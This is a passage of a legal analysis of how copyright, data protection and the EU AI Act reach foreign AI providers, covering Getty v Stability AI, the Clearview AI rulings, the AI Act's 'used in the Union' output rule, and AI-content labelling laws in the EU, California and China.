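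Getty received permission on 16 December 2025 to appeal on this point, according to Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending. If Getty wins, a provider that lets people in Britain download its model will have to consider whether training it in Britain would have been lawful. A provider that keeps its model on foreign servers and sends only outputs to British users would not be importing the model, so it could probably ignore the question. It would be odd to treat the two providers differently if they had trained on the same photographs.

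Getty won a small part of its trademark case. Some early versions of Stable Diffusion produced pictures with distorted copies of the watermarks that Getty and its subsidiary iStock print on their photographs. Smith found infringement, though Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as limited and historic. The place of training didn't matter to this claim because the question was what customers in Britain saw.

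Stability blamed the users whose prompts had produced the watermarks. Smith held the company responsible, since it controlled what the model had learned from.

### Clearview and the foreign police

Data protection law is less territorial than copyright because it protects people and attaches to where they are. Article 3 of the GDPR, which Britain kept in its own version after leaving the EU, sets out when it applies. It covers companies with an establishment in the territory, wherever they handle the data. It also covers companies with no establishment there if their processing is "related to" one of two activities:

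- offering goods or services to people in the territory, whether or not they pay
- monitoring the behaviour of people there, as far as the behaviour takes place there

Clearview has no establishment in Britain and sells nothing to people there. Customers such as police forces search its database of tens of billions of faces and receive matches along with related information, such as the web pages the pictures came from.

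In May 2022 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, fined Clearview £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice over its use of British residents' images. Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which cancelled both in 2023. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the tribunal agreed that Clearview's customers monitored people in the United Kingdom and that Clearview's processing was related to that monitoring. But the customers were all foreign police and security agencies, and the tribunal held that their work, and therefore Clearview's, was outside the scope of data protection law.

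The Commissioner appealed, and three judges of the Upper Tribunal reversed the decision on 6 October 2025. The tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) summarises their reasoning. The GDPR does not cover activities that EU states have reserved to themselves, such as national security. Clearview argued that its work was so closely tied to its customers' that a British regulator would in effect be supervising foreign governments. The judges disagreed. They considered the company's processing separately from its customers', as Slaughter and May's *London calling* points out, and a private business does not become exempt by selling to a state.

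The judges also read "monitoring" broadly. It can consist of automatically collecting, sorting and storing data so that somebody may later profile a person, without any human watching. Clifford Chance's *The reach of GDPR and the breadth of behavioural monitoring* (2025) quotes their comparison with a recording, which can amount to monitoring even if nobody ever plays it. On this view, Clearview did some monitoring itself, because its database reveals people's jobs, families, friends and tastes as well as their faces. The First-tier Tribunal had thought that Clearview only enabled others to monitor.

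Clearview would have lost even if the earlier tribunal had been right about that. The judges held that the words "related to" also cover a company whose processing relates to someone else's monitoring. If a police officer in another country uploads a photo of someone's face and finds out what that person was doing in Leeds, Clearview comes under British law, even though neither has any presence in Britain.

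### When the customers supply the connection

That second ground matters more for a provider than Clearview's particular business. In *World-Wide Volkswagen*, the US Supreme Court refused to count a customer's unilateral act as the seller's contact with a state. In *Football Dataco*, the European judges did consider the customers, but Sportradar had contracts with betting companies that served the British public, and it knew where its data were going. Clearview's customers were not serving anyone in Britain, and the test applied to Clearview does not depend on whether it knew or cared which country a search would concern.

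Two months later, a Vermont judge dismissed that state's case against Clearview, although the same database included people in Vermont. His decision does not conflict with the British one, because he was applying the constitutional requirement that the defendant have contact with the state, while the British judges were interpreting a statute written to apply based on where the monitored person is.

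The customer link applies only to personal data, only if the customer is offering goods or services to people in the territory or monitoring them, and only if the provider processes the data itself. (The EU's AI Act has a separate rule based on where people use an output.) Suppose an American company runs an AI service that foreign insurers use to compile profiles of British holidaymakers from their social media posts. The company's own computers handle the posts, so it is in much the same position as Clearview. If it instead sold the insurers software to run on their own machines and never saw the posts, it would have a good argument that it had not processed any personal data.

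If Getty wins its appeal, a provider that lets people download its model will face more legal risk under copyright law than one that hosts it. Under the Clearview ruling, by contrast, the provider that hosts the service faces more risk, because the data pass through its systems.

This is of little help to the doctor. The Brazilian user made one video and didn't monitor the doctor. The American company collected its training material to make a video generator, which is hard to describe as gathering data to profile people. The result might be different if an AI search assistant had compiled a file on the doctor's career, colleagues and habits for the user before making the video.

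### The Court of Appeal and the unpaid fines

In December 2025 the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Upper Tribunal decided only that the Commissioner had the power to fine Clearview, and sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether the fine was justified. Unless the Court of Appeal rules for Clearview, the First-tier Tribunal still has to hear that question, more than four years after the Commissioner imposed the fine.

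Clearview has mostly not contested its fines in the EU. The Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million the next year because the company had ignored its order, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. As far as is publicly known, Clearview has paid none of these fines. It called the Dutch decision unenforceable, which could be true even if Article 3 of the GDPR covers the company, because it keeps its assets in the United States, where courts generally do not collect foreign penalties.

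The Dutch authority responded by looking into whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. A company with no office in Europe can ignore a European fine indefinitely, but its managers might find a conviction harder to ignore if they wanted to travel there.

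## The EU AI Act: when an output is "used in the Union"

Copyright law generally follows the place of copying, and the GDPR's reach depends on whom a company serves or monitors. Under Article 2, which sets out whom the EU's AI Act covers, the Act can also bind a company outside the EU because someone uses the output of its AI system inside the EU, even if the company never offered the system to Europeans.

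Read literally, the rule could cover any foreign image generator whose pictures someone reposts to people in Europe. Its scope depends mostly on the meaning of "used", which the Act does not define.

### Who the Act covers

Article 2(1) lists seven groups:

- (a) providers, wherever they are based, that place AI systems or general-purpose AI models on the EU market or put AI systems into service there
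- (b) deployers that are established or located in the EU
- (c) providers and deployers outside the EU, "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union"
- (d) importers and distributors of AI systems
- (e) manufacturers that sell an AI system together with their product under their own name
- (f) the authorised representatives of providers that have no establishment in the EU
- (g) affected persons located in the EU

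Under point (a), as under other EU product law, a foreign company that wants to sell in the EU has to meet EU rules. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission considers an AI system to be on the EU market if it is supplied commercially there, including online through a cloud service or an API (a connection through which other companies' software can call the system). A company therefore needs no office or server in Europe to be on the EU market.

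The American company whose tool made the false video of the Dutch doctor blocked users in the Netherlands, but the AI Act treats the EU as one market. If the company sells the tool to people in Belgium, point (a) applies to it despite the Dutch block. It can stay outside point (a) only by keeping out of all 27 member states.

Point (b) applies wherever the output is used. A marketing agency in Utrecht that makes a deepfake for a Brazilian audience is a deployer located in the EU, so the Act covers it even if no one in the EU sees the deepfake.

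AI systems normally reach the EU through importers, distributors and product manufacturers, while authorised representatives deal with regulators on a foreign provider's behalf. These businesses give the authorities a nearby contact.

Point (g) covers affected persons, who have rights more than duties. *The 'Bouncing Ball' Effect of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Yusifli, 2024) explains that anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the responsible authority, and that affected people can ask a deployer to explain certain decisions. *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*, by Bartylla, a doctoral researcher in Marburg, argues against reading point (g) as extending the whole Act to any system that affects someone in the EU. The European Parliament's proposed version covered only systems already on the EU market, and Bartylla finds no sign that the policy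 changed when the wording did. If Bartylla is right, the doctor's home in the Netherlands does not by itself bring the video under the Act. In the Amsterdam case against xAI, by contrast, residence decided whom the judge's order protected.

### Systems that never enter the EU

Bartylla calls point (c) the output rule. The drafters explained it in *Recital 22*, one of the numbered paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, using the example of a European business that hires a contractor abroad for a task involving a high-risk AI system. The business sends its data out and gets the system's output back, while the system stays abroad. Without the output rule, a Dutch employer could send job applications to a contractor in Manila and receive a ranked list without having to check whether the ranking software met European standards.

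Bartylla distinguishes this outsourcing from what he calls offshoring, where the business that wants the output runs the system itself, but in another country. For example, a foreign company might use AI at its head office to rank applicants for a job in the EU. A foreign dating app might match its European users using a kind of biometric sorting that the Act prohibits.

The rule is technically difficult to apply to providers because the Act defines a provider as someone who places a system on the market or puts it into service, and defines both terms by reference to the EU. A company that has never supplied anyone in the EU could argue that it isn't a provider. But that argument would leave the output rule with almost no providers to cover, and EU courts usually avoid readings that deprive a provision of its effect. Recital 22 also expressly states that the Act should cover some systems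 that nobody markets or uses in the EU.

Point (a) mentions general-purpose AI models as well as AI systems, but the output rule mentions only systems. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk explains that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The output rule probably leaves out models because a model produces nothing people can use until somebody builds a system around it.

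Suppose a Californian company trains a model and licenses it only to a Brazilian firm, which turns it into a video app for Brazilians. If people in the EU use one of the videos, the output rule might cover the Brazilian firm, but not the Californian company as the maker of the model. The Californian company would also not have the duties of a company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. Mondaq's *A Practical Guide to the Extraterritorial Reach of the AI Act* lists these as keeping technical documentation, informing the businesses that build on the model, complying with EU copyright law and publishing a summary of the training material.

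The output rule may also cover systems that a company never releases. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) includes it among the possible grounds for applying the Act to AI that a developer uses only in-house. For example, an American laboratory might use an unreleased system to choose between applicants for a job in Dublin. The Act excludes pre-market testing and systems that exist solely for scientific research, but choosing staff is neither testing nor research.

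### What a foreign company would have to do

Coming within the Act's scope doesn't by itself oblige a company to do much. The duties depend on what the system does, and when the Commission proposed the Act it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements at all. The others fall into three groups:

- **Prohibited practices.** Nobody may use AI for certain purposes, such as some kinds of social scoring.
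- **High-risk systems.** Providers of systems for recruitment or credit scoring, among others, must manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight. The deployers have duties too, such as telling workers that the system will assess them. These rules start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain products that other EU safety laws already cover.
- **Transparency.** Since 2 August 2026 providers have had to tell people that they are dealing with an AI and mark its output in a form that software can read, and deployers have had to disclose deepfakes.

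The output rule seems to fit high-risk systems most naturally. An American employer that uses software in Ohio to score the performance of its staff in Utrecht is knowingly using the output on people in the EU. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026), a study of how the Act affects organisations in four African countries, gives the example of a European lender that relies on a credit score produced by a company in Lagos or Nairobi.

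In each of these cases, someone in the EU, or someone making a decision about a person there, acts on the output. It is harder to decide whether content is "used in the Union", because it can reach the EU without anyone planning it.

### Does it matter what the company intended?

Under the wording of Article 2, it is enough that the output "is used" in the EU, even if no one intended it to be. But recital 22 would apply the Act to companies abroad only to the extent that the output is "intended to be used in the Union". Hickman and Harper, lawyers at White & Case, noted the mismatch in *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* in 2024, shortly before the Act became law. They concluded that the output rule was "at best uncertain, and at worst aggressively expansive".

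Recitals are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has consistently held that they cannot create rights or duties, as Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* points out. That piece criticises recital 106 of the Act, under which providers of general-purpose models should respect EU copyright reservations even when they train elsewhere. A provider can object that no article of the Act imposes this duty. Recital 22 would narrow an article instead of adding to one, so a company would rely on it as a defence.

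The more serious obstacle to that defence is another Court of Justice rule, under which a recital cannot override an article's clear wording. It is debatable whether "is used" is clear enough to exclude intent. The phrase doesn't mention the company's intent, so a judge could either rely on the recital to fill the gap or conclude that intent doesn't matter.

The drafting history also leaves it unclear whether intent is required. According to Bartylla, Parliament had put the intent requirement in an article, and negotiators then moved it to the recital. The legislators may have meant to drop it as a binding condition, or they may have thought the recital would have the same effect.

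It is also unclear whose intention would count. A company that runs a general video tool has no plans for any particular video. Bartylla therefore thinks the relevant intention must be the deployer's or the private user's, and that knowing the output will be used in the EU should be enough. On that view, a provider could fall under the Act because of a user's plan it knew nothing about.

In July 2026, the European Commission took a middle course based on foreseeability when it explained the Act's transparency rules. Under its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a deployer outside the EU must comply if it foresees that its output will spread and be used in the EU. This covers deployers that direct or authorise distribution there, or that post a deepfake on the open internet. A deployer is not bound if the content reaches Europeans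 through channels that are "unforeseeable and outside their control".

The Commission's two statements leave open whether the Act covers a deployer that did not foresee the use but should have. The GDPR and the EU rules on consumer contracts avoid this problem because they depend on outward signs of whom a business wants to reach.

For a provider whose system is not on the EU market, "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use" should not alone be enough to trigger the transparency duties. The "or" favours providers, because one that knows people repost its videos in Europe could still call the reposting unauthorised if its terms of service forbid it. A regulator would probably answer that "alone" allows other evidence to count, such as the provider's failure to enforce a ban it knows users ignore.

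The guidelines do not bind the courts and cover only the transparency rules. Their wording on territory is also fairly new. *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists it among the main clarifications since the May draft.

### A logo in France

Hickman and Harper illustrate the problem with the example of a British graphic design company that uses commercial AI tools. A customer in Morocco orders a logo. After the company delivers it, the customer opens an office in France and uses the logo to market its services there.

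Under the literal reading, the Act covers the design company even though its designers knew nothing about France. The company is a deployer because it used an AI system in its work. The Act lists content among the outputs of an AI system, so the logo is an output, and the customer is using the logo in the EU.

Hickman and Harper then add to their example a contract that forbids the customer to use the logo in the EU. If the customer breaks the contract, the designers still come under the Act on the literal reading, even if they did everything reasonable to stay outside it. If the test is the designers' intention, they are outside the Act with or without the contract, because they made the logo for a business in Morocco. If the test is foreseeability, the contract is good evidence for them, and the customer's breach is an unauthorised use that they had no control over.

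The example leaves out that the designers, though within the Act's scope, would have no obligations under it, except perhaps to follow its rules on staff knowledge of AI. An ordinary logo is not a deepfake, and making one is neither prohibited nor high-risk.

The example is more worrying if the designers make a realistic video advertisement in which a famous footballer appears to praise the Moroccan company. That is a deepfake, which a professional deployer must disclose. Under the literal reading, the designers could be in breach as soon as the customer shows an unlabelled copy in Paris. The three readings then lead to different results:

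| What happens with the video | Literal reading | Reading with intent | Commission's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer shows it in France in breach of contract | Act applies | Act does not apply | Act does not apply |
| There is no ban, and the customer unexpectedly expands to France two years later | Act applies | Act does not apply | Probably does not apply |
| The customer says from the start that it will show the video in France | Act applies | Act applies | Act applies |
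| The designers post it on their own open website for British readers | Act applies if someone uses it in the EU | Probably does not apply | Act applies |

In the first row, the contract protects the designers only while they believe it is being followed. If they learn about the French campaign and then deliver a second video, they can hardly argue that its use in France was unforeseeable.

In the last row, a British company puts a deepfake on a website for British customers. Because the website is accessible worldwide, the Commission treats the company as foreseeing the deepfake's use in the EU. This is close to the accessibility rule that the Court of Justice rejected for consumer contracts in *Pammer* and for trademarks in *L'Oréal v. eBay*. The company could probably avoid this result with an effective geo-block, since the Court accepted one in the *Anne Frank* case, but few design companies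 would think to block EU visitors.

### Nobody has defined "used"

According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices define "use", which the Act itself does not. But the definition covers using an AI system, while the output rule depends on where someone uses what the system produced. The later transparency guidelines refer back to that definition and add only the passages on foreseeability.

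The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, postponing the high-risk rules and changing other parts of Article 2, but it left the output rule unchanged. No court seems to have interpreted "used in the Union", and in October Okoro and Radeljić still listed its meaning as an open question.

Guidance for businesses paraphrases the Act in different ways. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator that supervises parts of the Act, tells companies that it applies if a system's use "has an impact on people in the EU". This effects test is wider than Article 2, which requires somebody to use an output. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act High-Risk Systems*, written for American companies, refers instead to output "intended for use in the EU", as the recital does. A company could therefore get different answers from the two about whether the Act applies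 to it.

Other wording in the Act suggests that using an output means doing something with it. Article 2 excludes AI systems outside the EU market whose output people in the EU use exclusively "for military, defence or national security purposes", and Recital 22 refers to European authorities "making use of" output that they receive from foreign police. These phrases fit the lender with a credit score better than someone who scrolls past a video. They are not conclusive, since the drafters were thinking about armies and police forces and may not have considered videos.

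### Arguments for and against a broad reading

The best argument for reading the rule broadly is its purpose, which Recital 22 describes as preventing companies from circumventing the Act and protecting people in the EU. If the rule covered only intended use, a company could try to avoid the Act by saying it never asked where its output was going. People who lose a job or a loan because of a faulty system are also harmed just as much if the company that ran it hadn't thought about Europe.

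A broad reading, however, makes a company responsible for other people's choices when it can no longer respond to them. The Act requires providers to do much of their work while designing a system, before it goes on the market. A provider covered only because of its output might learn years later that it should have built the system differently. The reading would also strain international law's requirement of a genuine link between a state and what it regulates, since a single customer's breach of contract is a poor reason to regulate a design studio in Britain.

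Bartylla proposes a test that avoids both extremes. For outsourcing, he asks whether it would count as placing the system on the EU market if the contractor had supplied the system itself to the European customer. For other cases there are three steps:

1. If the system controls something physical, people use its output where that thing is. An AI that regulates the temperature of a server farm in Norway produces output for Norway, even if the servers are important to people in France.
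2. If another EU law already covers the activity and deals with essentially the same risks, the territorial limits of that law decide.
3. If neither applies, the output is used where the affected person is.

The middle step matters most. EU banking rules, for instance, do not cover a foreign bank when a European customer approaches it unasked, and the GDPR considers whether a foreign company intends to serve people in the EU. Bartylla sees no evidence that the AI Act was meant to upset these compromises. On this reading, a foreign bank that uses AI to assess a customer from Lyon who approached it unasked would also fall outside the AI Act.

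These limits have the advantage of being familiar to companies and judges. But the output rule would add little where other laws already apply, although Parliament and the member states evidently meant it to do something new. The test could also be hard to apply to deepfakes. Bartylla puts the transparency rules under the last step, but a fake video of a real person also involves personal data, so a provider could argue that the GDPR's limits should apply instead.

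He adds a safeguard for providers, based on the principle of proportionality in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Under it, the output rule would not apply to a provider that has done everything reasonable to keep people from using its output in the EU, for example by displaying warnings. This addresses Hickman and Harper's main complaint, because a careful company could protect itself. The *Anne Frank* ruling is consistent with this approach, since the Court did not hold publishers responsible for readers who got around an effective block.

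### Routing the output through people

A narrow reading also has a drawback, because companies can plan around it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) catalogues ways firms might do this through "avoision", conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. It gives the example of seed producers who, when the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, used radiation and chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that fell outside the rules. For AI companies, the motive would be money. The paper cites estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 and add as much as 17% to development costs.

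One way a firm could try to avoid the Act is to add what Yew and colleagues call a human veneer. The Act defines an AI system as machine-based and as having some degree of autonomy. If the software only gives advice that a person is free to ignore, the firm could argue that the arrangement relies partly on people and has no real autonomy, so it isn't an AI system. Yew and colleagues consider this a valid question, but also a dangerous loophole, because people tend to follow such advice too readily.

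The argument looks weak on the Act's wording. The definition of an AI system lists "recommendations" among the outputs such a system can produce, alongside predictions, content and decisions. The drafters therefore meant to include software that only recommends, and such software is still an AI system when a person makes the final decision.

A veneer might work better on the output than on the system. Suppose the contractor in Manila ranks the Dutch employer's applicants with AI, and an employee then reads the ranking, writes a short assessment of each person and signs it. The contractor can argue that the employer used an employee's assessment, not the output of an AI system. The Act doesn't specify when something stops counting as an AI system's output. Copying the ranking into a letter should not be enough, but the contractor would have a reasonable argument if the employee really interviewed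 the applicants and changed the order.

EU law sometimes relaxes its requirements when a person is involved in this way. AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest needs no AI label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. For chatbots, however, the Commission warns that the mere possibility of human review should not be used to avoid the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI. A court would probably look at what the person in Manila actually did, which is difficult to prove from Amsterdam.

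### Is watching a reposted video "use"?

If the company behind the doctor's video blocks the whole EU, it is outside point (a), and only the output rule could cover it. The video is plainly an output, so coverage depends on whether the Dutch viewers of the repost used it.

There is a good case that watching a video counts as using it. Watching is the only ordinary use of a video, and the transparency rules exist to keep viewers from being deceived. The Commission evidently thinks that a deepfake on the open internet can be used in the EU, and most website visitors do nothing with a video except watch it.

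The case against treating viewing as use is that the Act describes people who merely see AI content as "exposed" to it, and its military exclusion suggests that use involves a purpose. If a video were "used" wherever someone watched it, the output rule would apply to practically every popular AI clip in the world. To avoid that, a judge could hold that a newspaper or an advertiser uses a video, while its audience only receives it.

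Even if watching is use, the provider would probably fall outside the Act under the Commission's guidelines. A stranger's repost of a video requested by a user in Brazil looks like incidental downstream use, and the company's block shows that it did not authorise any use in Europe. The doctor could reply that everybody knows AI videos cross borders, but the Robinsons lost when they made that argument about their Audi. Only the literal reading would clearly support the doctor's claim that the Act covers the provider.

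The user's position depends on the exemption for "purely personal non-professional activity". The European Commission's examples of exempt use include people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. On that reading, the Brazilian user with a private grudge has no duty to disclose anything, however many people see the video. EU data protection law is stricter, since the Court of Justice has held that publishing someone's data on an open web page is not a purely private activity. The Court might not accept the Commission's example if a case reached it.

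Anyone who regularly earns money from an activity is acting professionally, so an influencer with paid advertising would lose the exemption. A rival surgeon who made the video to win patients would also lose it, since the activity must be both personal and non-professional. The exemption applies only to the deployer. When a private person makes a deepfake for a Christmas card, the provider still has to mark the picture, provided that the Act covers the provider.

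The stranger and the platform are outside the Act because neither decided how to use the AI system. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve the labels on content they carry, but the Act doesn't require this. Platforms' duties come from other laws, such as the Digital Services Act.

| Person or company | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Provider that blocks only the Netherlands | Covered, because it is on the EU market |
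| Provider that blocks the whole EU | Covered only under a literal reading, and only if watching is use |
| Brazilian user with a private grudge | Exempt |
| Brazilian agency working for a rival clinic in Utrecht | Covered, and must disclose the deepfake |
| Stranger and platform | Not deployers |

Even if the Act applied, its transparency rules would give the doctor limited protection. They require a company to disclose that a video is artificial, but they do not prohibit false confessions, and a properly labelled one could still be defamatory.

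### Enforcing the Act against a company abroad

National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that police product rules, enforce most of the Act. The doctor could complain to one without hiring a lawyer. Fines for breaching the transparency rules can be up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mishcon de Reya. The maximum for prohibited practices is €35 million or 7%.

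The Act requires non-EU providers that sell high-risk AI systems in the EU to appoint an authorised representative there. According to Mondaq's guide, this means there is always an accountable entity within the EU's jurisdiction. Yusifli explains that the representative checks that the provider has done its paperwork, keeps the documents for ten years, cooperates with the authorities and can resign if the provider breaks the rules.

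That is too optimistic about the output rule, which exists for systems that nobody makes available on the EU market. A company must appoint a representative before it makes a high-risk system available there, so the duty doesn't arise for these systems. They have no importer or distributor either. A company that only has to follow the transparency rules, such as the maker of the doctor's video, would not need a representative at all. An authority can order a company to withdraw a system from the EU market, but this has little effect if the company has never entered that market.

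In practice, authorities usually target whoever in the EU relies on the output. A Dutch lender that buys credit scores from a company in Lagos has an office, assets and a regulator, and Dutch authorities can question it under banking and data protection law even if they can't reach the Nigerian company. Okoro and Radeljić describe how such customers pass this pressure on to their suppliers through procurement questionnaires, warranties and audit clauses. A supplier that can't show how it tested its system may lose the contract. For a company that depends on European customers, that is probably a more credible threat than a fine, but it doesn't work on the video company, which has no European customers.

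Under the Commission's guidelines, a market surveillance authority may still treat a foreign provider's output as non-compliant even when its downstream use does not bring the provider under the Act. It is odd for an output to break rules that do not bind the company that produced it, and the guidelines don't spell out the consequences where they introduce the idea. The authority could perhaps tell a European business to stop using the output, but it could hardly tell thousands of private viewers to stop watching a video.

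There is little enforcement practice to go by so far. About a year after the bans on prohibited practices took effect in February 2025, no authority had announced any enforcement action over them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The transparency rules have been enforceable only since August 2026. The amending regulation gave new enforcement powers to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. However, EU law cannot make an American court collect a European fine.

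If a Dutch authority did fine the video company, it would therefore have the same trouble collecting as the Dutch data protection authority has had with Clearview, which has not paid. The fine would matter mainly if the company later wanted to open in Europe, because it would still owe the money. That should worry a start-up that has blocked the EU only until it can afford to comply.

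## Labels that travel with the content: the EU, California and China

The AI Act's output rule depends on where someone uses a video, which the company that made the tool may never learn. A duty to mark the video when it is created avoids this problem because the company marks every file the same way, wherever the user sends it. The EU, California and China all now impose such a duty. If the mark stays in the file, a viewer in a country the company never served can still learn that an AI system made the video.

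Software can read hidden marks, but viewers don't notice them. A company can put a hidden mark in the file's metadata (descriptive data stored with the content) or embed a watermark in the picture itself. A visible label is one that people can see or hear.

### Start dates and triggers

The EU's marking rules, in Article 50 of the AI Act, have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the EU market had until 2 December to add hidden marks, a grace period that has now ended (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Nobody has to mark pictures made before August. The Act's general territorial test, in *Article 2*, also governs the marking rules, and it leaves unclear which outputs count as "used in the Union".

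The California AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day. California timed it to coincide with the European rules, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content*. At first the Act covered only systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users, but an amendment, SB 1000, removed that threshold on 30 September 2026. Under the text published by CalMatters (2026), it now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is "publicly accessible within the geographic boundaries of the state".

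That is an accessibility test, like the one rejected in *Pammer*. A student in Osaka who puts an image generator online has to mark its pictures under Californian law if people in Los Angeles can open the site. But California's courts may have no power over the student, because they would need evidence that the student directed something at the state. The law therefore applies to many more people than California can sue. This gap mattered less when the Act covered only services with a million users, since most of those have customers in California.

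China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. The country's internet regulator issued them with a mandatory technical standard, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI Generated Content* (2025). The measures apply to companies covered by three earlier regulations, including one on generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China are exempt, according to Conventus Law's description of the 2024 draft. China's rules therefore apply under narrower conditions than California's.

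### Hidden marks and visible labels

In the EU, the provider must put a hidden mark on text, images, audio and video, and must give people a way to detect it. Both must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other companies' systems, as far as technically feasible. The European Commission considers feasibility an objective matter, so a start-up's lack of engineers doesn't make marking infeasible. A provider can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which generally asks for several layers of hidden marking, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026).

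A deployer, such as a company that uses AI to make a deepfake, must disclose that the content is AI-made in a way people notice without special software, so it can't rely on the provider's hidden mark. Private users are exempt, so if the Act covered the doctor's video, the only sign of its origin would be that hidden mark.

The EU no longer accepts marking as a remedy for some content. Jarovsky reports that since 2 December the AI Act has banned systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. Breaches carry the Act's highest fines.

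California requires a hidden mark on AI-generated images, video and audio, but not on text. The mark must convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. Providers must also offer a free tool that reads the mark. The original Act also required them to offer users a visible label, but SB 1000 dropped that requirement. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, argued that visible labels lead people to assume unlabeled content is authentic, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026).

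China requires both visible labels and labels in the metadata. The *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (AGORA, 2025) specify where providers must put visible labels, for instance on a video's opening screen. These labels must remain in files that users download. The metadata must include the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. If a user asks for a copy without the visible label, the provider may supply one as long as its terms make clear that the user is then responsible for labelling. The provider must keep a record for at least six months.

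The hidden marks differ in how much they help someone trace a file. The Commission wants the European mark to show how content was made, and it tells providers not to process information about the creator for this purpose. Californian and Chinese marks name the company. If the doctor's video carried a Californian mark, a Dutch lawyer could identify the company whose tool made it, and the company might be able to use the mark's identifier to match the video to a user's account. The lawyer would still need a court with power over the company to order it to disclose the account, and the mark would not show which country the user was in.

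### Licensees, platforms and people who repost

Providers often license their systems to other businesses, which may change them. In California, a provider must tell each licensee about the Act. If the provider learns that a licensee has altered the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or send a warning. A warned licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report back. If the licensee doesn't, the provider must report it to the state's attorney general. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) stresses that providers need not monitor their licensees, so those that don't will seldom learn of violations to report.

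In the EU, a licensee that modifies a generative system and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of a new system, with its own duty to mark the output. It may use marking technology from the maker of the underlying model, but it remains responsible if that technology fails. The Chinese measures have no separate rules for licensees. A licensee that offers the service to the public in China is itself a service provider.

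The laws differ most over platforms. The EU only encourages them to preserve marks, although the Digital Services Act lists prominent labelling among the ways the largest platforms can reduce risks. From 1 January 2027, California will require large platforms to look for data about a file's origin, show users what they find and not knowingly strip the data out, as far as that is technically feasible. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces the law as signed. The duty covers only data in widely adopted formats. A platform is large if it has more than two million monthly users, and the definition doesn't specify where those users are.

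From the same date, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) also forbids websites that host AI systems for download from knowingly offering generative systems that do not add the marks. This addresses a weakness of source marking, since no company is there to mark what a person generates at home with a downloaded model.

Since September 2025, China has required platforms to check files for signs of AI generation. If the metadata shows that AI made the content, the platform must add a visible notice saying so. If the metadata doesn't show this but the user declares the content AI-generated, the platform must label it as possibly AI-generated. If neither applies but the platform finds traces of AI, it must label the content as suspected AI content. In all three cases, the platform also writes its own name or code into the file.

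China's labeling rules are less strict than they sound. In Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, an official at the regulator explains that platforms don't have to run AI detection, and that the hidden label records only the most recent platform's details, to limit costs. Someone who finds a clip after four reposts could not use the label to trace its route.

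China is also the only one to bind private individuals. Anyone who posts AI content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label. Such a rule would at least have required the stranger who reposted the doctor's video to disclose that it was AI-generated.

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial trigger | System on the EU market, or output used there | System open to people in California | Service offered to the public in mainland China |
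| Hidden mark | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Visible label | Professional deployers, for deepfakes and some text | Large platforms, from 2027 | Providers, platforms and users |
| Platforms | Encouraged to keep marks | Must show marks and not knowingly strip them, from 2027 | Must check files and add notices |
| Private person who reposts | No duty | No duty | Must declare AI content and leave labels intact |

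### What viewers see after an upload

Platforms have mostly ignored hidden marks when the law allowed it. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a video made with OpenAI's generator Sora to eight large social platforms. The video carried a hidden mark in an industry format. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. The same month Indicator, a publication on digital deception, reported that several large platforms had labelled about 30% of the more than 500 AI-made posts it had put on them.

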